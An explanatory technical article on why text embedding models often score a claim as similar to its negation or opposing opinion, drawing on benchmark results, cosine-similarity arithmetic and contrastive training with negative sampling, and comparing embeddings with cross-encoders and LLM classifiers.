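# Why text embeddings fail to separate opposite claims, and why language model classifiers handle negation and stance better

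## What embeddings and classifiers do, and how two claims can be opposed

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a computer model calculates for a piece of text. Search engines, clustering tools and question-answering systems use embeddings to find similar passages. They treat two passages as similar when their vectors point in nearly the same direction, usually measured by cosine similarity, a score from -1 to 1. This works well for finding texts on the same subject but is much less dependable when those texts make opposite claims.

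*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tests nine embedding models on three sentences. The first is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The second is a rewording, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters had scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the original. The third adds a simple negation to the original. Eight of the nine models rated the negation as closer to the original than the rewording, though most readers would expect the reverse, and the ninth gave both sentences 0.95. One widely used model, gte-base-en-v1.5, scored the rewording at 0.82 and the negation at 0.94.

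Adding a negation can also make longer sentences score as more similar. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about Fulbright grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated.

Whether this is an error depends on how the score is used. Someone collecting everything written about polar bears and obesity wants a claim and its denial grouped together, while someone checking whether a source supports a claim needs to tell them apart. The human ratings cannot show whether it is an error because, as Cao points out, they use a scale based mainly on topic overlap that does not account for negation.

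### From text to vector

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The language model Llama 3 70B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 8,192 numbers in each token's vector (*Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, 2026). At this stage "not" has the same vector in every sentence.

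The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. After several layers, the vector for "help" in "may not help" can differ a lot from its vector in "may help".

The model now holds one vector per token and needs a single vector for the whole text. Pooling is the step that produces it. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, describe averaging as the standard method. For a text of n tokens with final vectors x₁ to xₙ, the embedding is

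μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

One alternative, max pooling, keeps the largest value in each coordinate. Some models use the vector of a special token at the start of the text, known as [CLS], and others use the vector of the last token. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, append an end marker to the text and use its final-layer vector, which has 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on model size. They chose the end because each token in the language models they started from draws only on the tokens before it, so only the last one has access to the whole text.

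Averaging seems like an obvious cause of the polar bear result. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that averaging dilutes any signal that only a few tokens carry, and "not" is one token. If the other tokens' vectors stay the same, adding a token with vector v to a text of n tokens moves the average from μ to μ + (v − μ)/(n + 1). Adding "not" therefore moves the embedding a tenth of the way towards the vector for "not" in a nine-token sentence, and a hundredth of the way in a 99-token paragraph.

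Token vectors already carry context from the whole text by the time the model pools them, as *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) stresses, so "not" can alter its neighbours' vectors before any averaging happens. Hara and colleagues measured how often averaging makes two texts look alike when their token vectors are spread out differently. On their scale, where 1 is total collapse, the older language model BERT averaged 0.396 and the embedding model GTE-base averaged 0.018. GTE-base starts from BERT and adds contrastive training, which pulls matched texts together and pushes unmatched ones apart. One of the other embedding models they tested did worse than the model it came from. The test pairs were random Wikipedia texts, mostly about unrelated things, so the results are weak evidence about a sentence and its negation.

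### What cosine similarity measures

For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so the result depends only on their directions.

Suppose a model gives each text just two coordinates. The first reflects subject and wording. The second reflects the text's polarity, which is positive when the text affirms the claim about polar bear DNA and negative when it denies it. Let the claim be (4, 1), its negation (4, -1) and the reworded claim (1, 1).

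- Claim and negation: the products are 16 and -1, which add up to 15. Both vectors have length √17, so the cosine is 15/17, or about 0.88.
- Claim and rewording: the products are 4 and 1, which add up to 5. The lengths are √17 and √2, so the cosine is 5/5.83, or about 0.86.

The negation scores higher, even though the sign of the second coordinate sorts the three texts correctly. The vector contains the information, but the larger first coordinate dominates the cosine. A different model's vectors might have no such second coordinate, and then no reweighting could recover the difference. These two faults can produce the same bad score but need different fixes.

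Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled coordinates. Raw scores also mean different things in different models. Cao found that the E5 family gives scores above 0.6 even to pairs that people rated as almost unrelated. A user can therefore learn little from a cosine of 0.9 without another pair's score for comparison.

### Three ways to compare two texts

An embedding model is one of several tools for judging how two texts relate. For detecting opposition, the most important difference between these tools is when the two texts can affect each other during processing.

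| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where the texts can influence each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | Each text separately | One vector per text, then a cosine score for the pair | Only in the final score |
| Cross-encoder | Both texts, joined into one input | A score or label for the pair | In the model's layers, through attention |
| LLM classifier | An instruction, the permitted labels and the text or texts | One of the labels, as generated text | In the model's layers, along with the instruction |

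*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) treats Sentence-BERT as the canonical bi-encoder. Reimers and Gurevych (*Sentence-BERT*, 2019) built it because comparing texts jointly is slow. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences requires 49,995,000 comparisons, which they estimate would take a BERT cross-encoder about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Sentence-BERT embeds the 10,000 sentences in about five seconds and calculates the cosine similarities in a hundredth of a second. A search engine can also store the vectors and reuse them for every new query.

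The drawback is that the same vector must be used for every later comparison. When a bi-encoder embeds the sentence about polar bear DNA, the input doesn't indicate that the next text will deny it. In a cross-encoder, attention can directly link "help" in one sentence to "not help" in the other. Reimers and Gurevych describe this as something like a word-by-word comparison.

An LLM classifier is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, instructed to answer with one of a fixed set of labels. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026), for example, the models received a text, a topic and a definition of each label, but no worked examples. The topic, which takes the place of a second text, can be as short as the name of a policy.

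These designs are easy to confuse because the same kind of model can be used in all of them. Zhang and colleagues built their embedding models on generative language models, but the result is still a bi-encoder. A user can put an instruction in front of the query, but this changes only the query's vector. From the same family they also built a reranker, a model that reorders a short list of search results. It takes the instruction, query and document as one input and computes a score from the likelihood that the next word is "yes" or "no". The reranker has the architecture of a cross-encoder, and its scoring method is close to that of an LLM classifier.

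Generating text costs far more than computing vectors. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) paid $154 to run the best generative model through 37 tasks and $0.11 to run an embedding model of nearly equal overall quality. Embeddings remain the default for large collections because they cost so much less, even though they have trouble separating opposite claims.

### Kinds of opposition

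People use "opposite" for several different relations, and a model can handle one of them while failing at another.

Negation is expressed by a word, or part of a word, that reverses or excludes something. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) includes markers such as "not" and "no", words of exclusion such as "besides", prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less", and verbs such as "refuse" and "lack" that are negative in meaning without any marker. It also includes antonyms, which are pairs of words with opposed meanings. An antonym such as "slow" is not negative by itself, as "refuse" is, and is an opposite only when compared with "fast".

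Two statements are contradictories when they can neither both be true nor both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". Contraries cannot both be true but may both be false, as with "He is happy" and "He is sad". A claim has several contraries but, in effect, one contradictory. For example, "Crime rose last year" has the contradictory "Crime did not rise last year" and the contraries "Crime fell" and "Crime stayed level", which also exclude each other.

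Antonymy is a relation between words, which are neither true nor false on their own, so two words cannot be contradictories. The effect of antonyms on a sentence depends on whether there is a middle option between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) distinguishes pairs such as odd and even, where every whole number must be one or the other, from pairs such as black and white, where something can be grey instead.

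Ordinary speech blurs the distinction between contradictories and contraries. Strictly, "I don't like him" could mean indifference, but most listeners take it to mean dislike. Similarly, "I don't think it will rain" usually means that the speaker expects a dry day. Such sentences have the grammatical form of a contradictory but are understood as a contrary, which matters when human annotators label them for a test.

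In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The contradiction label applies whenever the two cannot both be true, so it is broader than contradiction in logic and includes contraries. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "Crime doubled" entails "Crime rose", but not the reverse. Cosine similarity cannot capture this because it is the same in either order.

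Stance is the position a text takes towards a named target, such as a person, a policy or a claim. Li and colleagues describe stance detection as a function that takes a target and a text and returns one of three labels: in favour, against or neutral. Neutral includes texts that have nothing to do with the target. Two texts have opposite stances when one favours a target and the other is against it. Neither has to be a statement that could be true or false. For example, "Hands off our forests!" is a command, but it clearly opposes a logging permit.

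Sentiment is the positive or negative feeling a text expresses, whatever that feeling is about. "It is a disgrace that the Senate delayed the carbon tax" is angry but supports the tax. "I look forward to the day we scrap the carbon tax" is cheerful but opposes it.

### Where the definitions come apart

*It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) tests whether models can match a sentence to a paraphrase that negates its antonym. Given "I'm guilty", a model must choose the sentence with the same meaning from "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". The answer is "I'm not innocent", because the negation and the antonym cancel out. This works if everyone is either guilty or innocent, which is reasonable when the question is whether a person committed a particular act. It works less well for "That is not bad", which the test treats as a paraphrase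 of "That is good", because a film can be neither good nor bad. "Not bad" is still the closest of the three options, so the item is fair as a ranking question, but it doesn't follow that the two sentences should have identical vectors.

An opposing opinion may contain no separate negation word. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives an example in which a participant wants something to be legal and adds that "Religion has no place in politics". The opposing version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". A third text agrees with the participant in different words, asking for laws "without religious influence". An ordinary embedding model scored the opposing text as closer to the original (0.87) than the text that agreed (0.82). Counting negation words would not have helped, because the original and the text that agrees with it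 contain "no" and "without", while the opposing text has only the prefix of "illegal".

A negated sentence can also support its target. "We must not repeal the carbon tax" is in favour of the carbon tax, and "Repeal the carbon tax now" is against it. If the target is instead "repealing the carbon tax", both labels flip. A reader therefore needs to know the target to determine a text's stance, and a target that contains a negation adds another reversal to track. Li and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why all five models they prompted did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase.

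The hardest case is when two people take the same side for incompatible reasons. Suppose one critic of a bill to limit carbon emissions calls the limits too strict and another calls them too weak. Both oppose the bill, so a stance classifier should give them the same label. Their reasons are contraries, because the limits cannot be both too strict and too weak but could be about right. An NLI model should therefore mark the pair as a contradiction. The two critics would take opposite sides on tighter emissions limits in general.

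A campaign manager counting votes against the bill would want these critics' embeddings close together, but a researcher mapping the arguments would want them far apart. In the argument collection on which Reimers and Gurevych tested Sentence-BERT, two arguments are labeled similar only if they make similar claims and give similar reasons, and by that rule these critics' arguments are not similar. One cosine score cannot serve both users, and a bi-encoder normally fixes the vectors before anyone specifies the comparison. A cross-encoder or an LLM classifier can take the target as part of its input, which removes this obstacle, although the model still has to work out which side each critic is on.

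## How often embeddings confuse a claim with its opposite

A single model's error rate can vary widely between tests. BGE-large, a widely used embedding model, gives a claim's opposite a higher similarity score than its paraphrase in 20% of cases on one test and 94% on another. A likely reason is that the paraphrases in the second test share far fewer words with the original claim.

### Simple negation

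The polar bear sentences come from a larger experiment. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair by adding or deleting a word such as "not". Cao then measured whether an embedding model placed the first sentence closer to its partner or to its own negation.

The negation was closer to the original sentence than the partner was in 99% of the pairs that people had rated below 0.2. Those partners were about something else, so a comparison of topics should give this result. The negation was also closer in 52% of the pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which the rating scale describes as at least roughly equivalent in meaning. On average, then, the models place a sentence and its negation about as close together as two sentences that agree on the main point and differ in some details.

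Only the pairs with ratings above 0.8 have a clear right answer, since both sentences mean nearly the same thing. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs. Eight recent general-purpose models averaged 77%, ranging from 73% (e5-base-v2) to 84% (mxbai-embed-large-v1), and two older ones averaged 73%. The polar bear example, which no model got right, is much harder than a typical item.

A program that counted shared words would fail almost all of these items, because negating a sentence leaves nearly every word in place. The models must therefore capture negation to some extent. But even with the simplest kind of negation, they still place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase in almost a quarter of cases.

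### Negation combined with antonyms

Vahtola and colleagues designed SemAntoNeg, the 2022 test that includes the "I'm guilty" example, so that a wrong option tends to share the most words with the original sentence. The correct option adds or removes "not" and also replaces a word with its antonym, while each wrong option makes only one of these changes. Random guessing would score 33.3%, but always choosing the option with the most shared words would score close to zero.

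Some popular models came close to doing that. The most downloaded model in the library that Vahtola and colleagues tested, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored 1.9%. They also found that four paraphrase models that scored below chance mostly picked the option that differed from the input only by a "not".

Training data made a large difference. Fifteen models trained for natural language inference scored between 67% and 94%, while the general-purpose models ranged from 2% to 81%. Vahtola and colleagues suggest that inference datasets contain more negation, so models trained on them learn more about it. The benefit did not extend to paraphrases in general. One inference-trained model scored 87% on SemAntoNeg but 76% on a standard paraphrase test, where the best models exceed 90%.

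SemAntoNeg covers a narrow range of language. Every item combines "not" with an adjective, and that adjective is "good" in more than 270 of the 3,152 inputs. Vahtola and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule-based program could solve it, so a high score is weak evidence that a model understands negation. But if a model scores 2%, that is strong evidence that the cosine similarity between its embeddings does not capture even this simple pattern.

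Newer models do better but have not solved the problem. When Cao ran the test in 2025, the eight general-purpose models averaged 59%, with scores from 47% to 69%. gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a larger model built on a generative language model, reached 82%. Size alone does not explain that result, because SFR-Embedding-2_R, also built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, scored 59%. None of them matched the 94% scored by the best inference-trained model from 2022.

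### Opposing opinions

People rarely express opposing political views by just adding "not" to the same sentence, so Blair and colleagues started from 875 opinions that participants had written in online deliberations and surveys, on subjects such as abortion, campus protests and Brexit. They had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each opinion twice, once to change the wording but keep the opinion, and once to reverse the opinion but keep most of the wording. The original and its two rewrites form a hard triplet. An embedding model passes if it scores the agreeing version as closer to the original than the opposing version, so guessing gives 50%.

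In a sample of 2,000 triplets made with the same prompt, the opposing version shared far more words with the original than the agreeing version did, on average 70% compared with 12%. These figures are the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. By the same measure, the two polar bear headlines share 50%.

Blair and colleagues also built natural triplets, each containing a participant's own text, a statement that the participant rated more favourably and one that they rated less favourably. Random guessing would again score 50%. The table compares four untuned models (used as their developers released them) on all these tests. The SemAntoNeg scores come from Cao, except the one for sentence-T5-XL, which comes from Vahtola and colleagues.

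| Model | Simple negation (chance 50%) | SemAntoNeg (chance 33.3%) | Hard triplets (chance 50%) | Natural triplets (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 79.8% | 64.7% | 6.3% | 59.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 71.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% | 57.8% |
| e5-large | 76.7% | 60.8% | 26.7% | 60.4% |
| sentence-T5-XL | not tested | 81.2% | 48.3% | 65.2% |

Three of the four models score far below 50%, the level expected by chance, on the hard triplets. GPT-4o may have got some of the rewrites wrong, but random label errors would pull scores towards 50%, so they cannot explain a score of 6.3%. BGE-large almost always rates the text with the closer wording as more similar, even when its meaning is opposite.

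The results for sentence-T5-XL show that handling "not" and recognising which side an opinion takes are different abilities. The model gets four-fifths of SemAntoNeg right, but does no better than guessing when an opinion and its reversal share most of their words. Knowing that "not innocent" means "guilty" doesn't help a model connect agreeing opinions that use different reasons and vocabulary, such as keeping religion out of politics and wanting secular laws.

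### Why similarity still predicts approval

The same study contains evidence in favour of embeddings. On the platforms where participants voted to agree or disagree, Blair and colleagues ranked the statements each person had voted on by cosine similarity to that person's own text, then split them into five equal groups. Approval rose steadily from the least similar group to the most similar, by about 15 to 20 percentage points in total. All four models showed this pattern.

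This is compatible with failing the hard triplets because people who share an opinion often use the same words. Supporters of a higher minimum wage may write about rent and poverty, while opponents write about small businesses and job losses. A model that responded only to vocabulary would therefore place many texts from the same side close together without representing which side they were on. In the hard triplets, the texts that disagree share more words than the texts that agree, so the same model would give the wrong answer.

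The rise in approval is also less impressive than it sounds. Suppose approval climbs in even steps from 50% in the fifth of statements least similar to a person's own to 70% in the most similar fifth. People would still reject 30% of the statements in that top fifth. A randomly chosen approved statement would come from a more similar group than a randomly chosen rejected one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Three of the four models score between 58% and 60% on natural triplets, so the two findings are about equally strong.

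Neither kind of triplet gives a general error rate. The natural triplets would understate a perfect stance model's accuracy, because a participant can reject a badly argued statement from their own side. The hard triplets are deliberately extreme, and Blair and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in ordinary discussion. These cases matter more where near-identical texts with opposite meanings are common, as with successive drafts of a policy.

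### Asking for one side

In the tests so far, the model never receives an instruction to look for agreement, but a search engine can give it one. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, put an instruction such as "Find statements rejecting" in front of a claim and searched a collection of arguments for and against many claims. For each claim, they examined as many top results as the collection held arguments on the requested side.

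The first set of results covers 71 claims with almost equal numbers of supporting and attacking arguments, so a search that found the right topic but ignored the instruction would return the wrong side about half the time.

| Untuned model | Right side | Wrong side | Other topics | Wrong side, as a share of on-topic results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 41.9% | 38.1% | 19.9% | 48% |
| Instructor-XL | 53.1% | 45.9% | 1.0% | 46% |
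| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% | 40% |

A fifth of BGE-Large's results concern other claims, which is the only reason it appears to return slightly fewer wrong-side arguments than Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Among its on-topic results, the share on the wrong side is close to what we would expect if the instruction had no effect. Qwen3-Embedding-8B does somewhat better and almost never returns off-topic results, but two in five of its results support the side the user did not request.

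Shared wording cannot fully explain the confusion here. GPT-4o wrote the opposing texts in the hard triplets to resemble the originals, but in this collection, Sparacino and colleagues found that arguments on opposite sides of the same claim shared only about 9% of their words on average. The models still mixed up the two sides, although less severely than in the hard triplets.

The errors also depend on which side the user wants. On a larger set of 750 claims, Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned the wrong side in 38% of results when asked for attacking arguments and 29% when asked for supporting ones. The average claim in this set has more attacking arguments than supporting ones, so a model that ignored the instruction would be wrong in roughly 44% of results when asked for attacks and 56% when asked for support. The instruction therefore helped a lot in searches for support but only a little in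 searches for attacks. This may be because supporting arguments tend to restate the claim, which puts them closer to the query whatever the instruction is.

To test the instruction's effect, Sparacino and colleagues deleted its stance word, such as "rejecting", and measured the change in cosine similarity. If the word lowers the scores of arguments on the wrong side, deleting it should raise them. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, those scores rose by an average of 0.036 on the 71 claims and 0.024 on a set of real-world fact-checking claims. For the other two models, the average change on the 71 claims was no more than 0.002 in either direction.

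These changes are small, but even a small difference in scores can change the order of search results. It matters more whether the word separates the two sides. For BGE-Large, deleting it lowered the scores of right-side arguments by 0.010 and wrong-side arguments by 0.002, so the word had widened the gap between them by just 0.008. Sparacino and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a word can also make the query ungrammatical, which may itself affect the score.

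Blair and colleagues found that changing the instruction also made little difference. They asked Qwen2-1.5B-instruct to retrieve statements with "the same stance and underlying values" and scored it on the natural triplets. It got 53.8% right, the same as with its standard web search instruction. Another model, Stella-en-1.5B, scored 52.7% with the stance instruction and 52.8% with its standard instruction for comparing sentences.

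### Documents edited to state the opposite

Search engines usually compare a query with whole documents, where the disputed claim may be one sentence among many. To study this, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called CoverageBench-Negate in *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026). They started with six existing datasets that list the facts a complete answer to each query should cover, along with documents that support each fact.

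For every fact, a language model wrote a contradictory version. It then found the passage in a supporting document that stated the original fact and rewrote only that passage to contradict it. For example, it changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection to say that it "often remains elevated". Automatic checks rejected edits that failed to reverse the fact or disturbed the surrounding text. This left 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

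Two people reviewed 120 of the pairs, half of which an automatic check had flagged as doubtful, and both found flaws in some. One judged that the new fact contradicted the old one in 90% of the pairs, the other in 78%. They disagreed more about whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original fact, with one saying yes for 88% of the pairs and the other for 58%.

Abrishamchian and colleagues then compared how three search methods scored the two versions. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small are dense retrievers, which rank documents by comparing embeddings. BM25, a much older method, counts how often the query's words appear in a document, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for document length. The scores cover only pairs in which both versions reached the top 1,000 results, so each method has a somewhat different set of pairs.

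| Search method | Original scored higher, all edits | Original scored higher, edits to under 2% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.8% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | 52.2% | 56.3% |

Both embedding models are close to 50%, and their scores for the two versions typically differ by only about 0.01. We would expect this if the vector mostly reflects a document's topic, because editing one passage barely changes the topic. Any small difference that remains favours the original about as often as the edited copy.

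### Is the original the right answer?

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that the dense retrievers cannot reliably tell an original from its negation, and that BM25 is much better at it. The first conclusion reasonably describes the scores, but these percentages are not accuracy rates, because the queries ask for information on a topic without saying which version of a fact the user wants. Someone who asks what happens to white blood cell counts after an infection should see both documents if the collection contains both, so a search engine that detected the contradiction perfectly could still give them equal scores.

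The benchmark's other test rewards this behaviour. It adds the edited documents to the collection and measures how many of the original and contradictory facts the top 20 results cover. Abrishamchian and colleagues wanted to know whether retrievers favour facts that are familiar from their training data over what the documents state, so a strong preference for the originals would be a fault here. Scores of 56% and 52% show little sign of that, although they did not check that the edited facts conflicted with what the models had learned.

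BM25's higher figure is also hard to attribute to an understanding of negation, since the method only counts words. One possible explanation is that rewriting a passage sometimes removes query words. Another is that adding "not" makes a document slightly longer, which slightly lowers its BM25 score even if every query word is still there. The percentages count any difference, however small, so this effect could make the original consistently score higher. The study tested neither explanation.

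Coverage fell for all three methods after the edited documents were added to the collection. On a measure that gives less credit for repeating a fact, it fell by 17% for BM25, 22% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 25% for the Jina model, relative to their earlier scores. Some of that loss may have little to do with negation, because the top 20 results now have to cover more facts and two nearly identical documents can take up two of the places.

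Counting errors properly requires queries that specify one side of the claim. NevIR, an earlier negation benchmark, has such queries, one for each passage in a near-identical pair.

### Current models

The dense retrievers in these tests are among the best available. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked third and the small Jina v5 model eighth of 36 models in the general comparison by El Assadi and colleagues. That ranking combines classification, clustering, search and two kinds of sentence comparison, so a model can rank high and still confuse the two sides of an argument.

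Newer models have not done better on natural opinions either. Blair and colleagues compared 25 models on the natural triplets, including three versions of Voyage 4, released in January 2026. The Voyage 4 models scored between 59.3% and 60.5%, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9%. The best untuned model, sentence-T5-XL, published in 2022, scored 65.2%. The hard-triplet results cover only the four models in the earlier table, so they do not show whether Voyage 4 would also fall below chance.

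The newest evidence concerns sentiment, which is related to stance but not the same. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) tests eleven models released between 2021 and 2026, including two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, Jina v5 and Microsoft's Harrier. In every model, pairs of sentences with the same sentiment had higher cosine similarity on average than pairs with opposite sentiments, but only by 0.003 to 0.064. The study warns that a search for what customers dislike about a product would return relevant reviews but mix praise with complaints.

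## Why training places opposite claims close together

Most embedding models are trained in two stages, and neither does much to separate a claim from its opposite. In the first, a language model learns to predict words from the words around them. Opposites appear among the same words, so this stage gives them similar vectors. In the second, developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together until the vectors in each pair are close. This stage rarely includes examples that would push opposites apart.

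### Words that appear in the same surroundings

The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. This idea, the distributional hypothesis, explains why a computer can learn about meaning from plain text without a dictionary. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates the hypothesis's weak point with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". The words around "hot" and "cold" are the same, so a model that learns only from context cannot tell from these sentences that the two are opposites.

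Suppose we count how often each of three adjectives describes each of four nouns in a small collection of texts, and use each adjective's four counts as its vector.

| | water | weather | oven | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| cold | 10 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| scalding | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine similarity of "hot" and "cold" is 164/189, or about 0.87. For "hot" and "scalding" it is 0.73, because "scalding" describes fewer kinds of things. The last two columns distinguish hot from cold but contribute little to the total. Neural language models learn vectors by prediction rather than storing counts like these, but the effect is similar because the same predictions are useful for words that fit the same gaps in a text.

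Researchers knew about this problem before today's language models existed. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) reports that models of this kind returned both "conventional" and "informal" as words related to "formal". Its remedy gives more weight to the contexts that matter most for similarity, like "oven" and "ice" in the table. The new vectors separated antonyms from synonyms with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, which was clearly better than the standard vectors. The contexts therefore hold some information about opposition, but an ordinary similarity score captures little of it.

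### Tests on language models

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested three language models for the same problem, using 1,000 synonym pairs and 1,000 antonym pairs from the lexical database WordNet. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, cosine similarities were nearly the same whatever the relation between the words, though a slight difference reappeared in Llama's last layer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the relation from the model's internal vectors. At Llama's best layer, the probe correctly classified 98% of the antonym examples and 74% of the synonym examples.

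Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes the relation but that cosine similarity fails to capture it. But the probe had an easier task than the cosine test. It used vectors for whole sentences that contained both words, such as "The word A relates to B", whereas the cosine test compared vectors for words that the model had processed separately. The probe's success shows that Llama can recognise antonyms when it processes them together, but not that the separate vectors for "hot" and "cold" contain enough information to identify them as opposites.

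The cosines may also be uniform because a model's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, which would give every pair a high similarity, not just opposites. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair among about 80,000 words and found that many large language models gave high similarities even to random pairs.

Mahajan and colleagues' experiment with whole sentences is more informative because it compares different kinds of change. A language model wrote sentences built around 1,200 chosen words, along with altered versions. The researchers then measured the angle between the embeddings of each original and its altered version. A larger angle means a lower cosine similarity.

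| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | One word replaced by an antonym | Negation added | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 18.1° | 27.2° | 38.5° | 42.6° |
| SimCSE | 9.4° | 21.0° | 26.8° | 26.2° |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4° | 17.0° | 21.8° | 27.2° |

The edits in the first two columns each change one word, and the antonym moves the embedding further in every model, so the embeddings do reflect opposition. But in all seven models tested, a paraphrase moved the embedding further than an antonym did, presumably because it changes more of the words. This second comparison is rougher because the paraphrases and antonyms come from different sets of sentences.

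### The contrastive loss

The second stage of training could correct this. Contrastive training relies on a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. A common choice is InfoNCE, which Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, write for a search query q as

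L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, p) / τ) ]

Here p⁺ is the right passage, and the sum is over candidate passages p, which include p⁺ and some wrong passages called negatives.

- **sim(q, p)** is the similarity between the vectors of the query and a passage, such as their cosine.
- **τ**, the temperature, controls how much small differences matter. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies every similarity by 20.
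- **exp** turns each result into a positive weight, which grows quickly as similarity rises.
- **The fraction** is the right passage's share of the total weight. We can read it as the probability that the model picks the right passage.
- **−log** turns that share into a loss. A share of 1 gives a loss of zero, and smaller shares give larger losses.

Suppose the query is "evidence that coffee raises blood pressure" and the temperature is 0.05. The right passage supports the claim, an opposing passage denies it, and an unrelated passage is about volcanoes.

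| Passage | Similarity to the query | Similarity divided by τ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | 16.0 | 8,886,111 |
| Opposing | 0.78 | 15.6 | 5,956,538 |
| Unrelated | 0.10 | 2.0 | 7 |

If the only candidates are the right and unrelated passages, the right one gets more than 99.9999% of the weight and the loss is about 0.0000008, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from this example. Adding the opposing passage cuts the right passage's share to 60% and raises the loss to about 0.51.

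The two wrong passages differ just as much in how strongly training acts on them. The loss changes with a wrong passage's similarity at a rate equal to that passage's share of the weight divided by τ. This rate is 0.40/0.05, or about 8, for the opposing passage and about 0.00001 for the unrelated one. Training would quickly push the opposing passage away if it were among the candidates. If it is absent, the loss is the same whether its similarity is 0.78 or 0.85, which is higher than the right passage's similarity.

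### Which wrong passages a model sees

The easiest way to find negatives is to reuse the other examples in the batch, the group that the model processes together. Each query's correct passage serves as a wrong passage for all the other queries. A batch might contain a query about coffee, another about volcanoes and another about tax law, so these negatives mostly teach the model to tell topics apart. A passage that denies the coffee claim would appear only by chance.

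Developers can also search for hard negatives, which are wrong passages that resemble the right one. Wischounig and colleagues report the gains on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries. Each query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on, and the scores are averaged over all queries. Training with random batch negatives gave an average of 0.261. Adding negatives found by the word-counting method BM25 raised it to 0.299, and repeatedly using the model to find the passages it most confused with the right ones raised it to 0.330.

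This kind of search should turn up opposing passages, since they lie close to the query, but it also turns up many relevant passages that nobody had labeled. RocketQA estimated that 70% of the top unlabeled results were relevant. It used a cross-encoder to remove likely relevant passages from the negatives, and the score rose to 0.370.

A filter like this could easily remove opposing passages too. For the question "Does coffee raise blood pressure?", a passage that answers "no" is as relevant as one that answers "yes", so a cross-encoder trained to judge relevance should exclude both from the negatives. TriSampler, another method that Wischounig and colleagues describe, chooses negatives that are confusable with the query but clearly distinct from the right passage. A copy of the right passage with "not" added would probably be too similar to be chosen. These methods improve search by removing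 bad training examples, but they may also remove some that would teach a model to separate opposites.

### What counts as a match

The matched pairs matter as much as the negatives. If search data includes both a "yes" passage and a "no" passage as right answers to the coffee question, training pulls both towards the same query. This limits how far apart the passages can be, because when two vectors each have cosine c with a third, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. If both passages have a cosine of 0.90 with the query, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62, even though their claims are opposite.

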